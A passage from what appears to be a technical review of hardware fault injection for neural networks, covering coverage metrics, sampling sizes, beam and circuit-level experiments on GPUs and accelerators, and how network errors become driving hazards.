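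Leaving out faults that the program never reads does not solve this problem. Schirmeier and colleagues show this by replacing the idle instructions with ones that read the memory and discard the value. The program then reads the corrupted bits, so the faults count as activated and the coverage is 75% again.

The same thing happened with a real protection method. Schirmeier and colleagues added checksums and duplicate data to a test program called SYNC2, and its coverage rose from 87.07% to 98.76%. But the protected version took 32 times as long to run and used almost twice the memory. The number of failing sites rose from 85.5 million to 502 million, so the protection made the program nearly six times as likely to fail. In a second program, the same method reduced the number of failing sites by a factor of about 1,600. Coverage rose in both programs, so the increase alone could not show whether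 the method had made a program more or less likely to fail.

The remedy follows from a short calculation. Let *w* be the number of fault sites, *F* the number that lead to failure and *g* the small probability that a fault strikes any one site during a run. Two faults in one run are so improbable that they can be ignored: for a program that runs for one second in a megabyte of memory, Schirmeier and colleagues put the probability of one flip at about 10⁻¹³ and of two at about 10⁻²⁶. So

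P(failure) ≈ P(failure | one fault) × P(one fault) ≈ (*F*/*w*) × (*g* × *w*) = *F* × *g*

The size of the fault space cancels out, so the comparison between two programs depends on *F*, the absolute number of failing sites. Testers who have only a sample can estimate *F* by multiplying the sample's failure share by the size of the whole fault space. In the first example, this gives 1,000 in both cases (10% of 10,000 and 5% of 20,000).

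Harmless bits can easily dilute a neural network's failure share, the share of faults that cause failures. In the 32-bit classifiers that Geissler and colleagues tested, one bit in each weight accounted for almost all wrong labels from weight faults. If a developer stored the same weights as 64-bit numbers, each would still have about one dangerous bit, so the failure share would halve but the network would fail just as often. A larger network may also tolerate a higher percentage of flips than a small one and still fail more often, because its weights take up more memory.

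The single-point fault metric has the same weakness, since many safe faults raise it, as Bağbaba notes. The chip in the earlier example had 14.5 FIT of dangerous failures out of 1,000 and missed the 99% required for ASIL D. If its designers added safety-related circuits with another 1,000 FIT of safe faults, the metric would rise to 99.3% and the chip would pass. It would still exceed the hourly limit of 10 FIT, because the added circuits would leave the 14.5 FIT of dangerous failures unchanged.

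Schirmeier and colleagues conclude that engineers must stop using coverage to compare programs. Coverage remains useful for a single, fixed program if engineers combine it with the rate at which faults strike that program.

### Weighting by failure rate

The calculation above assumes that faults strike every site equally often. In a real computer, some parts fail more often than others, and some data are exposed for longer. A stored weight is exposed to particle strikes for a whole journey, but an activation is exposed for perhaps only a few thousandths of a second.

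Ignoring exposure can badly distort the coverage figure. A bit flip has the same effect at any point between a program writing a value and reading it, so testers often save time by injecting a single fault for that whole period. This is sound if each result is weighted by the length of its period. When Schirmeier and colleagues left out the weighting, they got a coverage of 53.83% for the unprotected SYNC2 program instead of 87.07%.

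For a complete chip, the failure rate is the sum over its parts:

failure rate = Σ λᵢ × (1 − *c*ᵢ)

where λᵢ is the rate at which faults strike part *i* and *c*ᵢ is the coverage measured there. Suppose faults strike the weight memory at 900 FIT, the activation buffers at 90 FIT and the control registers at 10 FIT, and that 2%, 1.5% and 60% of them, respectively, produce critical outputs. The three parts contribute 18, 1.35 and 6 FIT, about 25 in total, and the weighted coverage is 97.5%. If testers injected the same number of faults into each part and simply averaged the results, they would report 78.8%. If they used a framework tool that can't reach the control registers, they would report about 98% and miss almost a quarter of the failures.

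Many campaigns on neural networks publish the injection results without the λ values. Publishing those rates would still not show whether the injected flips resemble the faults that the rates describe.

### How many runs a campaign needs

Few campaigns can inject every possible fault, so most draw a random sample. Sampling theory gives the number of runs needed for a chosen precision:

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N* − 1) / (*t*²*p*(1 − *p*)))

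*N* is the number of possible faults, *e* the margin of error and *p* the expected failure share. The confidence level determines *t*, which is 1.96 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%. Testers who don't know *p* in advance set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a very large *N*, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula simplifies to 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,604 runs.

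The number of runs needed hardly depends on the size of the network. A fault space of one million sites needs 9,513 runs, and one of a trillion needs 9,604. This is why Ruospo and colleagues needed only 9,000 to 9,700 faults per layer. Raising the confidence to 99% at the same margin takes about 16,600 runs, and halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. Munir's 385 runs per fault pattern correspond to a margin of five points at 95% confidence.

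A margin of error of one percentage point is adequate when the failure share is around 20%, but not when it is around 1%, because the true value could then be close to zero or close to 2%, which is a large difference for a safety calculation. Testers need about 38,000 runs to measure a share of 1% to within a tenth of a point, and about 384,000 to measure a share of 0.1% to within a hundredth of a point.

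The margin of error covers only random sampling error. "95% confidence" means that if testers repeated the campaign many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share for that fault model, list of sites and set of inputs. The margin does not account for sites missing from the list. If the 676,213 faults in the Cadence campaign had been a random sample, their margin would have been about 0.03 percentage points. Adding the faults that the tool could not inject and reviewing the classifications changed the result by 0.57 points, almost twenty times as much.

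### When a campaign finds no failures

Suppose all 9,604 runs end without a critical output. The observed failure share is zero, but the true one need not be. If the true share is *p*, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 9,604 runs this is about 0.03%. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out a larger share but not a smaller one.

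How reassuring this is depends on how often faults occur. If particles corrupt the hardware 1,000 times per billion hours and at most 0.03% of the corruptions produce a critical output, there will be at most about 0.3 critical outputs per billion hours. That is far below 10 FIT (failures per billion hours), so for random faults, fewer than 10,000 runs without a critical output can be strong evidence.

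Openpilot's network has about 53 billion possible pairs of bits in the search that Zhao and colleagues describe, so a limit of 0.03% still allows for about 16 million dangerous pairs. The campaign has not shown that these pairs exist, but it can't rule them out. Lowering the limit to 1,000 pairs would take about 160 million runs without a failure.

### Stratified sampling

Simple random sampling wastes most of its runs. If only one bit in 32 can do damage, 31 of every 32 injections go to bits whose effect the testers could have predicted. Stratified sampling divides the fault space into groups, called strata, whose members are likely to behave alike. Testers sample each group separately and combine the results according to the size of the groups:

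*p̂* = Σ *W*ₖ *p̂*ₖ

Here *W*ₖ is the share of the fault space in group *k*, and *p̂*ₖ is the measured share of runs in that group that end in failure. Most of the runs should go to groups that are large or whose outcome is hard to predict. Groups in which flips never or always cause a failure need few runs.

The overall failure rate has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of all bits. Suppose the dangerous bits make up 1/32 of all bits and half the flips in them cause failures, while flips elsewhere do nothing. If testers inject 1,000 faults into each group, they will see 500 failures in 2,000 runs, or 25%. The correct estimate is 1/32 × 50%, or about 1.6%.

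*TreeFI* groups bit flips by the values they corrupt, since a flip's effect depends on the value. For each combination of layer and bit position, the method records which values occur in normal operation. A regression tree, an algorithm that splits a range where the behaviour changes most, then divides these values into at most about 15 intervals. Within an interval, flipping the bit changes each value by a similar amount. The method gives each interval a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 based on the size of the change, and assigns injections in proportion to *W*√(*r*(1 − *r*)). It injects faults only after this allocation, then checks whether the network's answer changes.

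To reach a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence on the activations of ResNet8, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while one existing statistical method needed 740,354 injections and just over seven hours. Across the models tested, TreeFI reduced the number of injections by an average factor of 44.9 for activations and 11.2 for weights, and by a factor of 72.1 in the best case.

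These figures deserve some trust because ResNet8 is small enough for an exhaustive campaign on its activations, and TreeFI's estimates stayed within one point of the exhaustive result. The larger models had no exhaustive result for comparison. For weight faults, TreeFI could only be compared with the older statistical methods, and it differed from them by less than 0.05 points. TreeFI also assumes, before any injection, that the size of a numerical change predicts how hard the outcome will be to estimate. When the risk score was set to switch too abruptly from low to high, most settings missed the one-point target. All the tests used single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers.

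Faster sampling reduces the computation needed to reach a given margin of error. It does not correct a wrong fault model or an incomplete list of sites, and *TreeFI* explicitly does not address whether the faults are realistic.

### Sampling the inputs

The effect of a fault can depend on the input the network is processing. Arlat and colleagues therefore recommend drawing both the faults and the input data at random from what the system is likely to meet in operation. *TreeFI* points out that choosing an activation fault requires choosing an image as well as a location. Whether a corrupted weight changes the network's answer also depends on the image.

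Campaigns usually sample faults much more thoroughly than inputs. Ruospo and colleagues ran tens of thousands of faults on 37 images, which gives well over a million comparisons between faulty and correct outputs. These comparisons are not independent because they all draw on the same 37 images, and testing more faults would not show how the network behaves on other images.

Suppose a driving network is tested on 37 randomly chosen road scenes, with enough faults on each to show almost perfectly how it behaves there. Even if none of these scenes is sensitive to faults, the calculation for zero failures shows that sensitive scenes could still make up nearly 8% of all driving. With 3,000 scenes, the limit would fall to 0.1%. With a fixed testing budget, it therefore usually makes sense to test many images with a few faults each rather than a few images with many.

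Choosing inputs at random from a data set helps only to the extent that the data set resembles real use. If the data set contains no night driving, the confidence interval does not apply to night driving, however narrow it is.

### The average fault and the worst fault

Arlat and colleagues distinguish two purposes of fault injection. Fault forecasting estimates how well a system will cope with faults in operation, and fault removal looks for weaknesses so that engineers can correct them. Schirmeier and colleagues note that the injected faults don't need to be representative when the aim is to find bugs, but their distribution in place and time is crucial when the aim is to measure protection.

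Results from one kind of campaign are therefore easy to misuse as if they came from the other. The guided search on openpilot led to a collision in about a quarter of runs. Because the search chose faults for the damage they do, that fraction does not estimate how often real faults cause collisions. The result does show that some faults cause collisions, which can be enough to justify a design change.

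A low average failure rate does not limit the damage from a fault that an attacker chooses. In a network with 53 billion possible pairs of bit flips, 16 million of which produce a critical output, a random pair is dangerous with a probability of 0.03%. An attacker who knows one of the dangerous pairs and can flip exactly those bits succeeds every time. Reducing the number of dangerous pairs to 16,000 would lower the average a thousandfold, but the only effect on this attacker might be a longer search for a suitable pair.

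Such attacks are physically possible. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly. *RAPID-DNN* mentions it among the causes of corrupted bits and notes that carefully chosen flips can significantly reduce a network's accuracy, but it tests random flips and excludes deliberate faults from its scope. That limit is reasonable for a study of natural faults, but it means the results can't support a claim about security.

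An attacker may not have full control, because not every bit in a chip will flip on demand. But an attacker who can cause random flips at will can still raise the fault rate above its natural level, even though the coverage stays the same. If each attempt has a 0.03% chance of causing a failure, the attacker needs about 3,200 attempts on average, which might take hours or less.

Engineers can bound the worst case only by testing every fault the fault model allows or by showing from the design that none of them can do harm. Exhaustive testing is feasible for single faults in a very small network. The ResNet8 campaign tested all 9.4 million activation faults in its fault space one at a time, but these faults form about 45 trillion pairs, which nobody has tested.

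## Whether injected bit flips resemble real hardware faults

Fault-injection coverage can support a safety claim only if the injected bit flips represent real hardware faults. This is doubtful for software injection, because a particle may hit a circuit that doesn't hold a value accessible to software.

### From a flip-flop to a tensor

A chip keeps the bits it is working on in flip-flops, small circuits that store one bit each and update with the clock. A neutron can flip a stored bit directly. It can also cause a brief current spike in nearby logic, which becomes an error only if a flip-flop captures it. The effect of a wrong bit depends on what the chip was using it for.

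A bit flip in a flip-flop often has no effect, because the flip-flop belongs to a register that no program is using. A flip in the cache, the fast memory beside the processor, can also disappear if the processor discards the corrupted copy of the data and later fetches a correct one from a lower level of memory (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024, *GPU Reliability Assessment*).

Most injection tools imitate a bit flip in a number the program is using, which produces one wrong value. But a flip in a stored instruction can change the operation or make it read the wrong register. A wrong address sends good data to the wrong place or stops the program with an illegal access. A flip in the signals that indicate when one circuit has data ready for another can hang both circuits indefinitely.

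On a GPU, one bit flip can corrupt many values at once. GPUs run thousands of threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp share control circuits. Most network layers run as matrix multiplications, which the GPU splits into rectangular tiles. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) write in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* that a fault that assigns a thread to the wrong part of the chip, or stops threads from synchronising, is likely to corrupt a whole block of the output matrix. In PyTorch this would look like a tensor with a rectangle of bad values, and someone inspecting the tensor could not tell that a single bit flip had caused them.

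### YOLOv3 in a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared injected bit flips with real faults by exposing two Nvidia GPUs, a Tesla K40 and a newer Tesla V100, to neutron beams at laboratories in Britain and the United States. A beam strikes the whole chip, including circuits that software can't reach, so the researchers didn't have to decide beforehand what a fault looks like. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, compared with about 13 an hour at sea level, and the experiments corresponded to more than 380,000 years of natural operation. Even so, fewer than one run in 1,000 went wrong, so the results were unlikely to include runs with two independent strikes.

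The K40 GPU ran YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet, and the V100 GPU ran YOLOv3, an object detector. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruptions in every configuration. For YOLOv3, 27% of silent corruptions in the 32-bit version and 21% in the 16-bit version were critical, meaning they changed which objects the network detected or how it labelled them. When the GPUs ran matrix multiplication alone, most corrupted results had more than one wrong element.

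A beam shows only the final output, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used injection to find out which errors could have produced it. They extended NVBitFI, the tool that corrupts GPU instructions, and compared four fault models:

- one flipped bit in the result of an instruction
- a random value in place of that result
- random values in all 32 threads of a warp
- zeros in all 32 threads of a warp

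The two warp fault models came from earlier circuit-level simulations in which one fault in a shared unit, such as the scheduler, corrupted the results of a whole warp. YOLOv3 received 2,000 injections per fault model in each number format.

In the 32-bit version, single flips led to an error in 2.9% of runs, while random values across a warp caused critical errors in 50.1%. With all four fault models combined, the share of critical errors was close to the share under the beam and 8.66 times the share from single flips alone. In the 16-bit version, it was 3.53 times the share from single flips.

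The factor of 8.66 therefore compares one kind of injection with another, and the beam results are used to confirm that the combination is realistic. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the four fault models' rates range from about 3% to 50%, so a different mixture could have matched almost any beam result in between. The experimenters injected the same number of faults with each model and did not measure how often each kind occurs in the hardware. They also injected faults only into video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam test. This probably raised the rates for all four models, so it casts more doubt on the match with the beam results than on the ratio between models.

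The experiment shows that single bit flips in instruction results missed the most damaging faults on these GPUs. The chips date from 2013 and 2017, and later studies of other hardware have not always found an error of the same size, or even in the same direction.

### One flipped bit or several

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the many wrong values in the beam tests to single particle strikes whose effects spread during the computation. A single particle can also flip several neighbouring memory cells directly, and engineers have long worried that fault-injection campaigns with one flip per run overlook this.

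Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2017) compared single and multiple bit flips in *One Bit is (Not) Enough*, using 27 million injections into 15 ordinary programs. In most of their campaigns, single flips caused a higher percentage of silent corruptions than multiple flips. Multiple flips were worse in 8% of the campaigns, and in most of these the highest percentage came from flipping at most three bits.

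For ordinary programs, assuming one bit flip per run is usually a cautious way to estimate silent corruption. It may be less cautious for neural networks. In the study of language models on GPUs described earlier, abnormal runs were about four times as common with eight faults as with one. But that count includes detected errors, and eight separate faults in one run would be extremely rare outside an experiment.

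Yang and colleagues point out that when one particle flips several bits, the bits are neighbours in the same structure and cannot belong to different threads or instructions. Adding more random flips to a fault-injection campaign therefore won't reproduce the damaged rectangles seen in beam tests. Testers need to inject errors that share a physical cause, such as 32 wrong results in one warp.

### Whether software injection ranks programs correctly

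An engineer choosing between two programs may only need to know which fails less often, not their true failure rates. Software injection is attractive for this because it is much faster than hardware-level simulation. In Yang and colleagues' study, the hardware-level simulations took 1,258 machine-days on a single processor core, and the software injections took 10.

In *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021) checked the rankings for ordinary processors. They simulated Arm processors in detail, running complete programs on an operating system. For each program and processor, they made 2,000 bit flips in each of five memory structures, including the registers and caches. They then compared these reference results with those of LLFI, which corrupts values in a compiler's intermediate code.

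Eight programs ran under both methods, giving 28 pairs of programs to compare. Software injection ranked 14% of the pairs in the wrong order on the Cortex-A57 processor and 29% on the Cortex-A72. The programs were the same, so the difference came from the hardware, which software injection ignores. It also got the most common type of failure wrong for 38% of the programs, for example by predicting silent corruption when most failures were crashes.

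Wrong rankings can lead engineers to choose a protection that makes failures more common. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos protected a program called sha by duplicating instructions and encoding its data. When they injected faults with LLFI, the share that caused a crash or silent corruption fell from 87.4% to 26.3%. In the processor simulation, it rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. The protected program also took 2.1 times as long to run, which exposed it to more faults, so it would fail about 2.7 times as often per run.

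Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPUs with 11 programs, mostly from scientific computing. Software injection with NVBitFI reversed the order of 23 of the 55 program pairs, or 42%, compared with about half expected by chance. They still found 23 reversals when they counted only flips in the register file to make the two methods more comparable. They partly attributed the poor GPU result to large register files that programs leave mostly unused. A particle may well hit an unused register, whereas NVBitFI always corrupts a value in use.

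In *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison*, Schirmeier and Breddemann (2019) are more favourable to high-level injection, but for the narrower purpose of comparing algorithms, where relative results are enough and errors in the absolute figures matter less.

The critics' percentages should also be treated with some caution. Their "true" rankings come from simulators, which have inaccuracies too. Both simulations leave the memories unprotected, so they include many faults that error-correcting memory would remove. The percentages count narrow reversals the same as wide ones, and sampling error alone may have reversed some close pairs. Still, 42% is too high for these problems to explain away, and an engineer who has only software results can't tell which pairs are affected.

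### Circuit-level simulation of the affected part

Simulating a whole chip circuit by circuit would answer most of these objections, but it is far too slow for a large network. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the work by simulating only the part of the chip that the fault touches. The tool is for systolic arrays, the grids of small multiplying units used in many AI accelerators. The units pass numbers to their neighbours at each clock tick.

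PyTorch runs the network until it reaches the chosen layer. The tool then sends one tile of that layer's activations and one of its weights to a circuit-level simulation of the grid, where it flips one bit in one register at one clock cycle. The simulated grid finishes its multiplication, and PyTorch puts the result, including any errors, back into the layer's output and continues. A single transient fault affects only this tile, so everything else can run at normal speed. On average, a campaign took 6% longer than software injection.

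The simulation shows error patterns that flipping a weight in PyTorch would not reproduce. Weights move through the grid from left to right, so in a row of eight units, a weight corrupted in the first column can spoil eight multiplications, while one corrupted in the last column spoils only one. Each unit also has a control bit that makes it take over the running total from the unit above. This bit should be 0 during a calculation. If a fault sets it to 1 in the top row, the error spreads down the whole column.

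Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. On average, 2.98% of the faults injected in software changed the top label, compared with 0.55% of those injected at the circuit level. Software injection therefore overestimated the effect of faults about fivefold, whereas single bit flips had underestimated it in the GPU experiment.

Both results can be right. Software injection leaves out the hardware's own masking, which makes its figures too high, and faults that corrupt many values at once, which makes them too low. Which omission matters more depends on the chip. In a GPU, a scheduler fault can corrupt a whole warp. The simulation of the 8×8 grid leaves out the rest of the accelerator, including its memories and main controller, and 8-bit integers can't represent the very large values that cause most of the damage in floating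 point.

The size of the error also varied between networks, so a single correction factor could not fix the results for both GoogLeNet and DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. GoogLeNet's failure share was 0.97% with software injection and 0.61% at circuit level, while DeiT-T's was 9.95% with software injection and 0.91% at circuit level.

Software injection matched the circuit-level ranking more closely for these classifiers than for the GPU programs. In the published results for the ten networks, 7 of the 45 pairs change order between the two methods, and one pair is tied under software injection. Some reversals involve tiny differences, such as the 0.01 percentage points between GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet at circuit level. Others could mislead a designer. Software injection rates both vision transformers as more than three times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, but MobileNetV2 has the highest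 circuit-level failure share of the ten.

### Weighting software faults by exposure

Another remedy keeps the injections in software but corrects how much each one counts. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) observe that common tools sample weights and activations as if each were equally likely to be hit, regardless of how long it stays in a flip-flop.

If the hardware is fully used and all flip-flops are equally prone to faults, the probability that a given fault hits number *j* is

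*p*(*j*) = *L* × *T* / *V*

*L* is the share of the running time spent on the number's layer. *T* is the share of flip-flops that hold numbers of its type, such as weights, and *V* is how many numbers of that type the layer has. The expected accuracy after a fault is then

Σ *p*(*j*) × *A*(*j*)

where *A*(*j*) is the network's accuracy when number *j* is corrupted.

Suppose 30% of the flip-flops hold weights. One layer takes 60% of the running time and has 1,000 weights, so the probability that a fault hits a given weight in that layer is 0.6 × 0.3 / 1,000, or 0.018%. Another layer takes 6% of the time and has 100,000 weights, so the probability for each weight is a thousand times smaller. A tool that picks weights at random would pick from the second layer 100 times as often as from the first, although real faults would hit the second layer's weights only a tenth as often. In YOLOv3, Tyagi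 and colleagues found that a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

The method was checked against circuit-level injection. The simulations covered every possible flip in one small layer on a systolic array, 2.6 billion in all, and random samples of flips in layers of other networks. The calculated and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. The method also predicted the accuracy of two complete image classifiers after a fault to within 1.6%, once it accounted for how much of the hardware was idle.

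Weighting does not supply *A*(*j*). To find it, the experimenter still has to know how a hardware fault changes the values in the computation. Here too, software injection can overstate or understate a fault's effect. Flipping a bit of a weight in PyTorch corrupts every output that depends on that weight, whereas a flip in the hardware register that holds the weight affects only the outputs computed before the next weight arrives, perhaps four of them.

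Tyagi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transient faults reduce accuracy far more than existing tools estimate. This seems to conflict with the ENFOR-SA result, but they also count control circuits for the whole accelerator, where a fault usually causes a crash and leaves no answer. Control flip-flops made up 17% of all flip-flops in their test design, and they hold no values from the network's tensors.

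### Failures that software injection cannot produce

Software can imitate many hardware faults if the experimenter already knows their effects. For example, it can write 32 random values into a tensor as easily as one. Other failures involve parts of the machine that the software never accesses.

| Hardware event | Result | Can software injection produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stored weight flips | One wrong weight | Yes |
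| A shared GPU circuit fails briefly | Many wrong values at once | Only if the experimenter specifies the pattern |
| An instruction's operation code or register number flips | Wrong operation or wrong input | Yang and colleagues know of no software-level tool that injects this |
| A finished result flips in the cache | Wrong output that no later instruction reads | No |
| A signal between two circuits flips | The system stalls | No |

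Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos call a fault "escaped" if it corrupts a finished result. The program computes the result correctly, but a bit flips while the result is in the cache, before another device reads it. No later instruction reads the wrong value, so neither the program nor a software tool can detect the fault. In their processor simulations, escaped faults made up 29% of the visible faults on average and up to 62%. Yang and colleagues found the same effect on GPUs after running every thread three times and taking a majority vote. Software injection showed no remaining silent corruptions, but hardware-level simulation still showed some.

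*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about stalls. Belle II, a particle-physics experiment, produces more data than it can store, so a neural network on a programmable chip helps to select, within microseconds, what to keep. The researchers injected faults into a circuit-level simulation of the complete design used in the experiment, not into the running hardware. They flipped bits about 1.44 million times across 211,245 signals and looked for stalls and for output that the receiving equipment could not read. They did not count results that were readable but wrong.

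The network accounted for 55% of the signals. The rest belonged to parts that prepared its input, processed its output or handled communication. A test of the network alone would have missed the most sensitive part, the input stage. When each part received flips at the same rate, the input stage failed soonest, after an average of 30 microseconds of simulated time, compared with 47 for the network.

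The measured survival times also depended on where the researchers looked for failures. When they watched mainly the final output, the input stage seemed to survive for 142 microseconds, because a stall early in the chain takes time to show at the end. All of these times are useful only for comparison, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected many faults into each run, at a rate far above the natural one. They did this because testing one fault per run would have taken about 488 days.

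### Permanent and intermittent faults

Unlike a transient fault, a fault in a worn or badly made circuit can be permanent. Software can imitate permanent faults in weight memory well by injecting stuck-at faults, as Ruospo and colleagues did. A defect in a multiplier is harder to imitate, because the same multiplier serves many weights in many layers. If an 8×8 grid computes a layer with 100,000 outputs, each unit produces about 1,560 of them. A stuck bit in one unit could damage any of those outputs, more outputs in the next layer, and the same ones again in the next image, so simulating a single tile would no longer be enough.

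Permanent faults can also stop the machine. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2021), who injected stuck-at faults into an accelerator on a programmable chip while it ran four networks. Stalls, timeouts and early terminations outnumbered losses of accuracy. Triplicating the critical modules reduced the failures only slightly, which Xu and colleagues attributed to vendor circuits they could not modify.

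Intermittent faults come and go, for example because a weak connection fails only when the chip is hot. To inject one realistically, testers have to choose how long each episode lasts and how often it returns. None of the beam or simulation experiments above covers such episodes, so they give little basis for that choice.

How long a fault lasts also affects recovery. Geissler and colleagues assumed that one response to a detected error would be to repeat the calculation. This should work after a transient fault in an activation, but a permanent fault in a multiplier can make the second attempt fail in the same way as the first. An intermittent fault can last long enough to spoil both attempts and then disappear before a diagnostic test finds it.

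## When a wrong network output becomes a hazard

A fault-injection campaign on an isolated network evaluates only the network's output, for example whether the top label changed. The vehicle's safety depends on whether that output leads to a hazard, such as following too closely or leaving the lane. The rest of the system may prevent a large output error from causing a hazard, but a small error may build up until the car is in the wrong place.

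### One degree at 30 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with its heading off by one degree. It drifts sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or about 0.52 m/s. If its network processes 20 images a second, the car drifts about 3 cm between images. If nothing corrects the heading, it drifts about 1 m in two seconds, or 40 images. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so by then it has crossed the line.

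A wrong steering angle builds up differently, because the car keeps turning. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a simple model in which the heading θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = *v* tan φ / *L*

where *v* is the speed, φ the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. With *L* = 2.7 m and a speed of 30 m/s, an error of 0.1 degrees in φ turns the car by about 1.1 degrees every second. The sideways drift grows with the square of the time. It is less than a millimetre after one frame and about 1.2 m after 40.

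The strictest error limit that Chen and colleagues used for their steering networks was 15 degrees. Even if that refers to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, it allows an error of one degree at the front wheels, ten times the error in this example. An error that size hardly matters for one frame, but if it lasted two seconds at motorway speed, it would take the car off the road.

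### What feedback can correct

These figures assume that nothing corrects the drift. In a moving car, the next image shows the road from a slightly different position, and an intact network steers back. A fault that lasts one frame therefore does little harm in most situations. In the example, it leaves the heading off by about 0.06 degrees, which the network corrects over the following frames.

A corrupted weight affects every frame, so the later outputs may be wrong too. Whether the drift continues depends on how the damaged network still responds to the car's position. Suppose its steering is too far to the left by a constant angle *b*, but it still steers back by an angle *k* for every metre the car is off centre. If the steering is otherwise stable, the drift ends where the two cancel out, at a distance of

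*y* = *b* / *k*

With *b* = 0.1 degrees and *k* = 0.5 degrees per metre, the car settles 20 cm left of centre, which is harmless. With *b* = 1 degree and the same *k*, it would settle 2 m left of centre, partly in the next lane. If the fault has made the network insensitive to the lane lines, *k* is close to zero and the drift doesn't stop.

In other designs the network only estimates where the lane is, and a separate controller steers. The lane-centring system in Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, works this way. Its controller turns the wheel according to the estimated distance from the lane centre, so it can correct for a gust of wind but not for an error in the estimate. If the network places the lane centre 30 cm too far to the left, the controller will steer the car there and hold it there.

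Feedback also needs time and space. Jha and colleagues express the available space as a safety potential:

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

Here *d*_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*_stop is how far it travels while braking to a stop at the hardest comfortable rate. The car is safe while δ is positive. In one of the paper's examples, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle moves into the gap ahead and cuts δ from 20 m to 2 m. At that moment an error raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. A moment earlier, the same error would have had to reduce δ by 20 m before the car became unsafe.

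### Steering networks tested alone and in a simulated car

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They injected no faults, so their results are about testing methods and not bit flips. They tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from a public competition that were trained on video of real driving. Each computes a steering angle from front-camera images.

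The researchers used a commercial simulator, PreScan, to create 90 driving scenarios. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and speed, and chose the scenarios so that every pair of attribute values occurred at least once. They tested each network on every scenario twice, once offline and once in a closed loop. In the offline test, the network received a fixed sequence of simulated images, and the researchers compared its steering angles with the correct ones. In the closed-loop test, the network's output steered the simulated car, and the researchers measured the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. They counted a distance of about 1 m or more as a safety violation.

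For the offline test, they set a matching limit of 2.5 degrees on the average steering error, assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a reaction time of 2.7 seconds. This agrees with the heading calculation above, since a heading error of 2.5 degrees at that speed moves a car about 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds.

| Network | Violations in closed loop (of 90) | Violations missed offline | Scenarios flagged offline | Flagged scenarios with a violation |
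|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 violations, or two thirds. In one of the missed scenarios, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, but in the closed-loop test the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute such cases to small errors that accumulate. Their offline measure was poorly suited to detecting this because it averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction. A network that makes the car wobble by steering one degree too far left and then one degree too far right gets the same score as one that makes the car leave its lane by always steering one degree too far left.

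Of the 76 scenarios that the offline test flagged for large errors, however, 74 had a violation in closed loop. In the other two, the car stayed just inside the limit, but the researchers found that it would have gone further off centre on a longer road. They conclude that large offline errors always lead to violations. But the cars violated the limit in 83% of all scenarios, so even flags assigned at random would have been right about five times out of six.

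Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to find conditions under which the offline test would be enough, so that engineers could skip some of the time-consuming simulations. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule was only 71% accurate at predicting agreement between the tests. The rules differed from one network to the next.

An earlier comparison by Codevilla and colleagues (2018) also found only a weak correlation between offline errors and driving performance. The correlation was stronger when the offline test used absolute instead of squared errors and included images from cameras pointing to the left and right. The extra cameras probably helped because their images resemble those a car would record after turning off course, which are rare in recordings of good driving.

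The disagreement should disappear if the network's output does not affect its next input. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver, and they expect offline testing to be enough in that case.

### How a complete driving system absorbs errors

Ul Haq and colleagues connected each network directly to the steering of a simulated car. A complete driving system has more software between the network and the wheels, and this software can remove even large errors. Jha and colleagues injected faults into two such systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo.

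Researchers flipped bits in the results of randomly chosen GPU instructions in DriveAV, one fault per run, for 2,400 runs. In 1.9% of the runs, the fault silently changed the throttle, brake or steering commands. In another 7.35%, the software crashed or hung. None of the runs produced a hazard, which they defined as coming within 1 m of an object ahead or leaving the lane. They expected a backup system to handle the crashes and hangs, but did not test one.

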